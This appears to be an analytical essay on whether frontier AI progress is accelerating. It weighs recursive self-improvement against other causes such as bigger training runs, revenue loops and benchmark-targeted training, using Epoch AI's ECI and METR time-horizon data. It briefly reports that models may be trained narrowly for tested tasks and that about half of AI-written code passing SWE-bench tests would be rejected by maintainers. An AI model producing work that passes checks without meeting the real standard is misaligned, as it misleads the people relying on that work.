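A company can also spend far more on one model than the trend predicts. Suppose the ECI normally rises 14 points a year, 9 from compute growing fourfold and 5 from better algorithms. If a company trains one model with four times the compute expected for its date, that model gets the next year's 9 compute points early and scores 23 points above the previous year's model. If the following year's model returns to the trend, it has the same compute as the large one and gains only the 5 points from algorithms. After that, the yearly gain returns to 14.

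Todd described this as bringing future capabilities into the present, and considered it one of the more plausible explanations for the strong results of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026. If the company continued to spend four times the old trend, it would keep the lead, and the yearly gains would be 23, 14 and 14, which is an ordinary level shift.

The next one or two models are therefore more informative than the large model itself. Unreleased models can also help, since they may come sooner. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step, but its internal ones point to a lasting change.

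### Revenue that buys compute

Better models bring in more money, which buys more compute, which makes the next models better. This is a feedback loop even if AI does no research at all. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition under which the loop accelerates by itself: a 1% improvement in capability must bring in enough extra income that the compute and data it buys improve capability by more than 1%. As a formula,

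elasticity(revenue, capability) × [elasticity(capability, compute) + elasticity(capability, data)] > 1

where elasticity(X, Y) measures how strongly X responds to Y. The condition assumes that the rate at which compute and data accumulate rises in proportion to revenue.

If we use the same conversion of 6.5 points and leave out data, each extra ECI point would have to raise revenue by about 17%. At 14 points a year, revenue would have to grow about 8.6-fold a year. Todd's figures for the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, show revenue growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold.

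Anthropic therefore appears to be above the threshold, but this comparison probably exaggerates the loop's strength. It counts all revenue growth as the result of better models, though some of Anthropic's growth came from taking market share, which doesn't increase the industry's total revenue. More money also buys less compute when chips are scarce. Todd reports that chip rental prices rose 30% in four months, after years of falling about 30% a year. Spending also depends on investors' expectations, which can rise or fall faster than revenue, because investors still finance much of what AI companies spend.

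Above the threshold, the revenue loop produces the same upward curve as the research loop, though probably more slowly, since companies have to collect the revenue, buy chips and often wait for new data centres. Cunningham and colleagues call the result self-sustaining because they let compute respond to income. It doesn't meet the narrower definition used here, because the revenue loop would stop if companies could get no more chips. A record of compute over time would therefore distinguish the two loops better than any test of the curve's shape.

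### Training aimed at the kinds of task that are tested

Companies may train their models specifically for the skills that benchmarks measure, which would raise scores on those skills much more than on others. Epoch AI found some evidence of this when it compared four measures. The ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests all accelerated, but an index built from a newer version of the machine-learning test WeirdML did not. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have had little reason to train for those conditions. However, the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real acceleration.

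Newsroom America's account of METR's November update gives similar evidence. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But these results show how good the models are at tasks that need judgment, and are weak evidence of how fast they are improving. A skill can start low and still rise quickly, so showing that progress has accelerated unevenly would require testing several generations of models on the same tasks.

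A research loop could also produce uneven acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter for the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could improve much faster at coding and at optimising its own training while its other skills improve at the old rate. Companies also aim much of their reinforcement learning at coding, which could produce a similar pattern without a loop.

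New tests of the same skill are a better way to distinguish narrow benchmark training from real improvement. If a company has trained its models narrowly for existing coding benchmarks, they should do worse on unfamiliar programming tasks of similar difficulty. A real improvement in coding, whatever caused it, should carry over to those tasks.

### The signs side by side

The table compares the six causes. Entries with the same letter are signs that two or more causes share.

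| Cause | First change | Later curve | Timing | Companies | Skills | After accounting for inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research feedback loop | Gradual rise in slope (a) | Bends upward (c), or straightens if the loop is weak (d) | Months after strong agents enter internal use | First where agents help most | Perhaps checkable tasks first (e) | Acceleration remains (g) |
| New training method | Jump (b), then steeper slope | Returns towards the old pace | No necessary link to agents | Each company as it adopts the method | Often checkable tasks first (e) | Gain from the method remains (g); gain from scaling it disappears |
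| Faster growth in compute, staff or data | Rise in slope, gradual for research inputs (a) | Straightens (d), then slows if input growth slows | Follows the inputs | Those that expand fastest | Broad (f) | Disappears (h) |
| One very large training run | Jump (b) | Slower until the old trend catches up | Release of the large model | One company | Broad (f) | Disappears (h) |
| Revenue loop | Gradual rise in slope (a) | Bends upward above the threshold (c) | Follows revenue and chip deliveries | Those with fast-growing revenue | Broad (f) | Disappears (h) |
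| Training aimed at tests | Jump (b) or rise in slope on those tests | Flattens as the tests saturate | Follows the choice of training tasks | Those that train for the same tests | Tested kinds of task only | Remains on those tests (g), unless training data counts as an input |

"Accounting for inputs" means checking whether scores rose faster than the growth of compute, staff and data would predict. This removes the effects of an investment surge but not those of a new method, because new methods and AI-assisted research both raise algorithmic efficiency. Timing is more useful for separating these two. An acceleration that began before a company had useful agents can't be due to them. If it began several months after staff started using strong agents, AI-assisted research could be the cause, but so could a new method that happened to arrive then.

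Outsiders rarely have the data needed to separate these causes from recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI carries out and how they divide their compute. METR had access to some of these figures for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. That finding leaves open how much of the acceleration was due to compute for experiments.

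### Why the causes can mix

AI can speed up the introduction of a new method. Reasoning training, for example, needs many problems with checkable answers and code to run and grade the attempts, and AI agents can write much of both. Suppose a method offers 16 ECI points, which people alone would take two years to obtain. If agents cut this to one year, the method adds 16 points a year instead of 8, but its gains run out a year earlier. The record would show a strong acceleration shortly after agents came into use and then a slowdown, a pattern that neither the method nor the agents would have produced alone.

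AI can also lead a company to buy more compute, because researchers who produce ideas faster need more experiments to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective research labour, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast as it was originally.

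There is no single correct way to divide that doubling between AI and compute. AI gets 46% of the credit for the increase if it is added first, but 63% if compute is added first, because AI contributes more when there is compute to test its ideas. If the company bought the chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, one could credit AI with the whole increase. For Anthropic, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half once the extra compute is counted separately.

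*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that requires progress to be twice as fast as the best rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Compute bought because of AI could count as either cause, so how it is classified could affect whether the threshold is met.

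The research and revenue feedback loops can also combine, and their strengths add up in the full condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive. The weaker research loop described earlier has a strength of 0.5 on this scale, where 1 is the threshold. If revenue triples every year while the ECI rises 14 points, and better models cause all the revenue growth, the revenue loop has a strength of about 0.51. Either loop alone would fade without outside help, but their combined strength of about 1.01 is just above the threshold.

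## Telling a one-time jump from a lasting change of rate

A new training method or one very large training run should make scores jump. A research feedback loop, or faster growth in staff and compute, should make them climb more steeply. One regression equation can estimate both effects at once:

score = a + b·t + J·D + s·D·(t − T)

Here t is time in years, T is the date of the suspected break, and D is 0 before T and 1 from T on. The old trend has slope b. J is the size of the jump at T and s is the change in slope, so the slope ratio is (b + s)/b. In a level shift, J is positive and s is zero, while in a pure slope change J is zero.

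Suppose an index has been rising 14 points a year. The table compares a 7-point jump with a doubling of the slope.

| Months after the break | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-point jump, slope stays at 14 | 7 | 10.5 | 14 | 17.5 | 21 |
| No jump, slope doubles to 28 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |

*Points gained since just before the break.*

After six months, both series have gained 14 points, and a series with a 3.5-point jump followed by a slope of 21 points per year would have gained the same. A single model released then can't show which pattern occurred, however accurately the benchmarks measure it. After twelve months, the two series are 7 points apart. Models released in the first few weeks after the break would also help, but there may not be any.

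### Choosing the break date

Researchers can take T, the date of the break, from an event outside the scores, such as the release of o1, or try many dates and keep the one that gives the smallest total squared error. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates in an analysis of 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. It required the two lines to meet at the break, which sets J to zero.

The best-fitting date for the change in slope was 8 April 2024. ECI scores rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it. The 90% intervals were wide: 6 to 11 for the old slope, 13 to 18 for the new one, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio between them. The interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration of 40%, in October 2024.

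Searching for the date makes a break look more certain than it is. Random scatter in a perfectly steady record will produce small bends, and the search picks the largest one. If a researcher tested ten unrelated dates, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one would be 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so testing 5,000 candidate dates adds far less risk than 5,000 independent tests would, but the ordinary 5% threshold still doesn't apply. In the standard test for a break at an unknown date, the cut-off rises from about two standard errors to about three. With a record as short as this one, it is safer to simulate thousands of steady records with the same scatter, find the largest break in each, and count how often it is at least as large as the one in the real data.

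Epoch AI compared the broken line with a single straight line using the AIC and the BIC, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. The broken line scored better by 5.2 on the AIC and 3.4 on the BIC. Both calculations count the break date as one parameter, which is probably too small a penalty for a date chosen from 5,000 candidates. Counting it as two would reduce the differences to 3.2 and 0.6.

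The broken line also scored better on the AIC in 90% of 2,000 resampled versions of the record, and on the BIC in about 80%. This suggests the result doesn't depend on one or two particular models. Resampling can't show how often a steady trend would produce a similar break, because every resample comes from a record that already has one.

### Eight curves on four measures

A curve can fit old scores closely and still forecast badly. So in April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to earlier scores and tested which best predicted later ones.

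| Curve | Formula | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Steady |
| Reasoning split | One line each for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Jump and slope change |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two if the BIC prefers them | Possible break at a date chosen from the data |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slope rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Slope rises by the same amount each year |
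| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Slope keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Slope rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Reaches infinity at t₀ |

Epoch AI fitted them to the ECI, METR's time horizons, a mathematics measure and WeirdML V2. The time horizons were already on a log scale, so an exponential curve fitted to them is a double exponential in hours.

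The test used expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's forecasts were from the later scores. It then added the next model, refitted every curve, and repeated this to the end of the record. The main comparison used the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared forecast error) over the six months after each fitting period. This method penalises a flexible curve that follows the scatter in past scores, because such a curve usually forecasts badly.

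A burst of releases can distort the result, because a busy period adds more data points than a quiet one. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with only record-setting models, with the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and with two daily series of the best available score. It reached the same broad conclusions each time.

Small differences in error between curves can depend on a single model. Epoch AI dropped each observation in turn, or each block of 10% in the daily series, and checked whether the ranking changed. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best-performing fits. With 20 models or fewer, a curve can join by beating the winner when just one model is dropped. Epoch AI calls the procedure approximate and doesn't present it as a formal test.

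Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on the ECI, the time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several curves with steadily rising slopes also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

Among the causes compared earlier, a new training method is the natural explanation for a jump followed by a steeper slope. But the two-line fit had an advantage over the other curves. By 2026 it was clear that reasoning training had mattered, and this fit could use which models had it, while the other curves had only release dates. That is a milder version of choosing the break date after seeing the data. A research feedback loop could also produce smooth curves like the others, so their good forecasts don't rule out that cause.

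On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. This is consistent with training aimed at the tests, but the record is short. The first fitting period ended in January 2025, four months after o1-preview came out, so all the forecasts started after the suspected break.

A straight line fitted to a record this short can also hide a jump. If a year of evenly spaced scores contains a 5-point jump in the middle, the jump adds 7.5 points a year to the slope of the best-fitting line. Forecasts from that steeper line might stay accurate if progress had also become faster after the jump.

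### A straight line since September 2024

By September 2026, 13 reasoning models had set records, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. Their scores are close to Epoch AI's straight line, which rises 14.2 points a year, and typically differ from it by 1.2 points. GPT-5 Pro is the furthest from the line, at 2.2 points below it.

Someone who picked the endpoints after seeing the scores could still find what looks like a sharp acceleration. The record rose at 7 points a year from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 Pro in October, then at 21 points a year from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Deviations of about 2 points around a constant trend are enough to produce this slope ratio of 3.

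If we add a curvature term to the fit of the same 13 scores, the slope rises by 2.6 points per year each year, with a standard error of 2.5. This estimate is compatible with no curvature and also with a good deal of it. The self-sustaining loop described earlier, with a total elasticity of 1.2, would stay within 1.4 points of a straight line for two years, and the scores here scatter by about that much.

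The straight line is therefore consistent with a method that companies were still scaling up, faster growth in inputs, or a research loop too weak to sustain itself. It is evidence against a strong loop running since 2024, which should have visibly bent the line by mid-2026.

One company could also have sped up without affecting this line. The public frontier consists of the best model from any company, so a company that starts behind can improve faster than the others for months before it sets a record. Anthropic set no records between o1-mini's release and Fable 5, so its slope needs to be analyzed separately.

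### Whether the faster pace came before reasoning models

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the first break date ends before the release of the first reasoning models. If that estimate is right, reasoning training can't have started the acceleration.

A fit that requires the lines before and after a break to meet can date the break too early. On 12 September 2024, when o1-mini came out, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models stood 4.7 points above its line for non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rose by 14.2 points a year and the other by 6.4, so if we extend them backwards, they meet in early February 2024. A fit with no jump term would therefore tend to turn a jump in September into a slope change several months earlier.

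The September 2026 data contain 18 models that set an overall record, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Fable 5. If the two lines fitted to their scores have to meet, the best break is in February 2024 or earlier, and the squared errors add up to 31. If a jump is allowed and the break is fixed at o1-mini's release in September 2024, the total falls to 19. Both versions have four parameters, so the lower total is evidence for a jump at that date.

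Models without reasoning training also sped up, so it is still unclear when the slope changed. Their best score rose from 126.2 in March 2023 to 127.6 in April 2024, a gain of 1.4 points in 13 months. Over the next ten and a half months it rose to 137.6, a rate of about 11 points a year. Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year averages a nearly flat period and a steep one.

Part of that rise came before o1. Four models set records between February and June 2024, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their scores rose at 11.5 points a year. The slope since September 2024, 14.2 points a year, is only about 1.2 times as steep. Nearly all the evidence for a larger slope change in this dataset comes from one earlier model, GPT-4.

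GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Even at the bottom of that range, progress from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus would have been only 6 points a year. In Epoch AI's data, no model passed GPT-4 for almost a year, so the evidence for a slow pace in 2023 doesn't depend entirely on one measurement. The pace in spring 2024 is less certain, because the four records span just 3.5 points, less than the width of the 90% interval for any of the first three.

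Older models don't help much to establish the previous pace. In the extended data that Epoch AI used for its first estimate, the best score rose 4 points a year between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Claude 3 Opus. Starting from DeepMind's Gopher, which is only three months older than GPT-3.5, gives 10 points a year. The scores from that period are based on few benchmarks, and Gopher's interval is 27 points wide.

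Most likely, progress picked up in early 2024 and reasoning models then added a jump. The earlier change may have come from heavier reinforcement learning that began before o1, or from OpenAI's rivals catching up with GPT-4. After September 2024, developers could also use reasoning models to produce training data for ordinary ones.

A research feedback loop probably didn't cause either change. In Epoch AI's copy of METR's data, GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) has a time horizon of about 7 minutes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has one of about 19 minutes. These models could write short pieces of code for researchers, but they couldn't have done much of the work behind o1.

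### The scores of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave it a record ECI score of 174, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The September line projected 167.9 for that date, so Fable 5.2 was 6 points above it, or about five months ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon scored about the same, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, put the two at the top of the index.

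Bogaart and colleagues called the jump notable and wrote that AI's contributions to AI research could accelerate progress, but they cautioned that Fable 5.2 was a single data point. That one point would raise the fitted slope from 14.2 to 15.6.

How unusual the score is depends on which errors one counts. Earlier record-setters were usually within 1 or 2 points of the line, so 6 points is a clear departure by that standard. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date is much wider, from 164.3 to 173.9, and a score of 174 is at its upper edge. The interval is wider because it includes uncertainty in the index itself. Epoch AI refitted the trend to 500 resampled versions of the ECI, and the top of the scale varied considerably between them.

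The wider interval is the better guide here, because the line and the new score come from different editions of the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 points, 3 fewer than in November, and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Fable 5.1's score rose to 166 in October, when *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied it. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar revision of 2 or 3 points, the change of edition accounts for at most half of the gap.

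Epoch AI also changed its statistical method that month. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new version, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

The newest models may be more affected than that average suggests, because they get perfect scores on some tests. A logistic curve reaches 100% only at infinite ability, so the index has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. Tim H (2026) drew attention to the effect of the replacement value in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, recording a perfect score as 99.9% instead of 99% raises the implied ability by 11 points. A model's other results dilute this effect, but it raises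 only the strongest models' index scores.

If the departure is real, it is close to the worked example at the start of this section. Fable 5 was almost exactly on the trend line in June 2026. Either a 6-point jump at any time in the next five months or a doubling of the slope since June would explain Fable 5.2's score. By June 2027, the best score would be about 182 after a jump and about 191 if the doubling lasted. If the November models were merely ahead of the old trend and that trend continued, the line would reach 176 by then.

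Because Anthropic and OpenAI are tied, an unusually large training run at one company is a less likely explanation, unless both companies did one at about the same time. The tie could have come from a shared method, faster growth in inputs, or AI-assisted research at both companies.

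## Superexponential and stepped growth in the time-horizon record

METR's time horizons are a second record to check for acceleration. The two common readings are a single superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last, and a stepped exponential, with one constant doubling time until some point in 2024 and a shorter constant one since then.

As with ECI scores, a self-sustaining research loop should eventually produce superexponential growth, while several causes could produce stepped growth. But time horizons can also grow superexponentially for a reason unrelated to the pace of research.

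### The published doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1, and compared the trends under both suites.

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

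*Brackets give METR's confidence intervals. The 197-day figure uses the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not remeasure.*

Doubling times get shorter as the starting date moves later, as both readings predict. If the pace changed only once, the doubling time should now stay near its new value, but on a single curve it should keep falling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of one hour on the new suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released almost a year later. That is one doubling every 97 days, no faster than the 89-day trend. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with doubling times from 57 to 144 days.

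Earlier estimates had put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14 hours. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, out of roughly six since early 2024, so the trend hardly changes.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May. According to Newsroom America, the November update by Kinniment and colleagues then added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

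Opinions about the shape of the trend have tended to follow the latest result. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and reported no very large jumps. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the superexponential forecast in the scenario *AI 2027*. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but seven weeks later thought this was much too conservative.

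*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, notes that the change of pace in 2024 is less clear in the 80% horizons. These aren't a fully independent check, because the 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve (METR, 2026). Better results on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, because they flatten the fitted curve.

### How a horizon can become infinite

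Suppose an agent makes mistakes at a constant rate of λ per hour, with hours measured in human working time. It notices and repairs each mistake with probability r, and any mistake it doesn't repair ruins the task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

probability of success = e^(−λ(1 − r)t)

and its 50% time horizon is

h = ln 2 / (λ(1 − r))

As r approaches 1, the horizon goes to infinity. An agent that repairs every mistake can complete tasks of any length, even if it makes as many mistakes as before. The table shows three ways the chance of recovery could rise, assuming one mistake an hour.

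| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gains: chance of recovery | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Horizon in hours | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Accelerating gains: chance of recovery | 50% | 55% | 65% | 80% | 100% |
| Horizon in hours | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | No limit |
| Unrepaired share halves yearly: chance of recovery | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
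| Horizon in hours | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 11.1 | 22.2 |

In the first case, the agent improves by the same ten percentage points every year, without any feedback from AI to research. Its horizon still grows superexponentially, by 25%, then 33%, 50% and 100%, and becomes infinite in year 5.

In the third case, the horizon grows exponentially and never becomes infinite, so the ability to recover from mistakes doesn't necessarily make growth superexponential. It does if the share of unrepaired mistakes falls by a larger percentage each year than the year before.

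With a small change to the model, an agent can have an infinite horizon at a finite level of ability, without perfect recovery. Suppose the agent can find and fix a mistake later, and the task succeeds if the work is correct at the end. If the agent works correctly for an hour on average before making a mistake, and then takes an hour on average to fix it, its work is correct half the time in the long run. Its chance of success never drops below 50%, however long the task, so its 50% horizon is infinite. For an infinite 80% horizon, it would have to fix mistakes four times as fast, in 15 minutes on average.

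Real failures are less random than either version assumes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that when the same model attempted the same task repeatedly, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. METR's kind of model would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. Many failures therefore seem to occur because a particular model can't do a particular task, rather than because of bad luck spread evenly over the hours. Missing skills could still lead to the same result, though. If longer tasks mostly combine the skills that shorter ones require, there may be no limit to the length of task that a model can complete once it has learned all of those skills and can keep track of its work.

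People fail more often on longer tasks too. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's fixed success rates therefore probably understate progress towards human-level performance. An AI that matched people at every task length would have an infinite horizon relative to them, but its 50% horizon could still be finite. Using a stronger set of human results moved the post's estimate of when AI would reach human level on these software tasks from early to late 2026.

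### What a research feedback loop would add

The growth of time horizons is the product of two rates:

doublings per year = (doublings per unit of ability) × (units of ability gained per year)

The growth rate of time horizons depends on how fast models gain ability and how much each gain increases the length of tasks they can complete. A research feedback loop makes ability grow faster, while better recovery from mistakes can make each further gain in ability add more to task length. If horizons go from three doublings a year to four, ability may be growing a third faster, or each doubling may need a gain in ability a quarter smaller than before. A chart of horizons against release dates shows only the combined effect.

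In the first two cases in the table, the accelerating gains could come from a research loop, while the steady gains involve no speed-up. Yet both horizons start at 1.4 hours and reach 3.5 hours in year 3, and they differ by at most about 20 minutes before then. To tell the cases apart, a researcher would need the recovery rates themselves, for example from the records of what each agent did.

The ECI provides a rough check on time horizons because it doesn't measure ability by task length. If each doubling of the horizon still corresponds to about five ECI points, the recent pace of 14.2 points a year implies a doubling every 129 days, almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023. On that comparison, horizons have grown about as fast as the rise in ECI scores would suggest.

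The 89-day doubling time for models since 2024 would mean that only about 3.5 ECI points now go with each doubling, which is what we would expect if longer tasks were becoming relatively easier. But METR's new suite includes only 14 models, so the lower number could also come from a few uncertain measurements. If horizons bent sharply upward while the ECI stayed straight, the cause would more likely be the time-horizon measure, whereas a bend in both would make faster growth in ability more plausible, whatever its cause.

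### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, even though both are tenfold increases.

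Leading models crossed this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, just when the trend seems to have steepened. Steady improvement would carry models through the range quickly and then more slowly beyond it, which could look like a temporary acceleration.

METR's published numbers happen to avoid most of this distortion, because METR's method assumes a straight relation and the flat stretch therefore has little effect on them. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their own estimates of each model's ability, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than their own corrected horizons were. METR's chart is thus a better record of ability than of literal task length, and the flat stretch probably doesn't explain the faster growth since 2024.

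The same may not hold for the longer tasks METR is now adding. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty could level off again, or climb more steeply, beyond the roughly 30 hours their data cover. Leveling off would speed up the growth in horizons and a steeper climb would slow it, even if the pace of research stayed the same.

### When the curves separate

The simplest hyperbola, which steady gains produce in the recovery model, already looks wrong. On that curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling took four months, the horizon would be infinite four months after that. But more than three doublings followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet over the next year, and horizons are still finite. METR also found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did.

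Gentler curves are harder to reject. As an example, take a horizon of one hour in February 2025 that is doubling every four months. Measured in doublings since then, with t in years, the three forms are:

- exponential: 3t
- double exponential: 12(e^(t/4) − 1)
- hyperbolic: −12 ln(1 − t/4)

Growth on both superexponential curves initially speeds up at a rate of 25% a year. That rate stays constant on the double exponential. On the hyperbola, each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite in February 2029. The table also includes a stepped exponential, which doubles every seven months until February 2024 and every four months afterwards.

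| | March 2023 | February 2026 | November 2026 | February 2027 | February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.0 minute | 8 hours | 38 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| Stepped exponential | 2.5 minutes | 8 hours | 38 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| Double exponential | 2.4 minutes | 11 hours | 96 hours | 220 hours | 10,800 hours |
| Hyperbolic | 2.2 minutes | 11 hours | 120 hours | 320 hours | 102,000 hours |

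GPT-4's measured horizon in March 2023 was 3.5 minutes, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. That rules out the plain exponential with a four-month doubling time, but the step and both curves fit. All four forms fit the result for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but their predictions for February 2028 include horizons of three months, five years and fifty years of full-time work.

A factor of two is a useful threshold for telling the curves apart, because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the central estimate to a little over twice it. The hyperbola reaches twice the exponential in late July 2026, and the double exponential does so in early September. The hyperbola and the double exponential don't differ from each other by a factor of two until June 2027. If growth sped up half as fast, the double exponential wouldn't reach twice the exponential until about May 2027.

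The record up to early 2026 could not distinguish between the forms because, by the time their predictions separated, horizons had passed the 16 hours that METR could measure reliably. The longer tasks in the November update are therefore needed to choose between them.

A reanalysis titled *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reached a similar conclusion by fitting whole curves to METR's task results up to GPT-5.2. An exponential, two superexponential curves and a curve that eventually levels off all fitted about equally well. The exponential had a doubling time of 4.3 months and reached a one-month horizon in September 2028, while a quadratic curve reached it in November 2027. The 95% intervals for those dates overlapped by seven months. For a 125-year horizon, the central dates were July 2032 for the exponential and December 2029 for the quadratic.

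The reanalysis also included a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimated date barely moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. One of the curves could bend up or down, and its best fit bent upward. In a reply, METR's Thomas Kwa guessed that an exponential or slightly superexponential curve would fit best over the whole period since 2019.

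### Objections to the tasks and METR's replies

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated how long the rest would take. It accepts that this makes individual horizons imprecise, but the larger suite reduced the uncertainty. The upper limit for Opus 4.5's horizon was 4.4 times the central estimate with the old tasks and 2.3 times with the new ones.

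The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR changed the suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The new suite alone cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which makes growth look 26% faster. For comparison, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the new suite better overall.

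Errors in the human times affect the trend less, since an error shared by all tasks changes every horizon by the same factor. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertain times, failed human attempts and tasks with only estimated times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%.

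Errors that grow with task length could still change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, and asked METR for the data. If METR had, those people would have finished sooner than typical professionals, so the measured lengths of the longest tasks would be too short. Recent models' horizons would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than METR reported.

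Another objection is that the tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed widely. Transformer's follow-up to its *Against the METR graph* argues that the other benchmarks share the same weaknesses, since many of their human completion times are guesses and AI companies train heavily for all of them. If so, agreement between these benchmarks is weak evidence. METR's method also works poorly in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human completion time poorly predicted AI success on video-understanding tasks.

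METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. Agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

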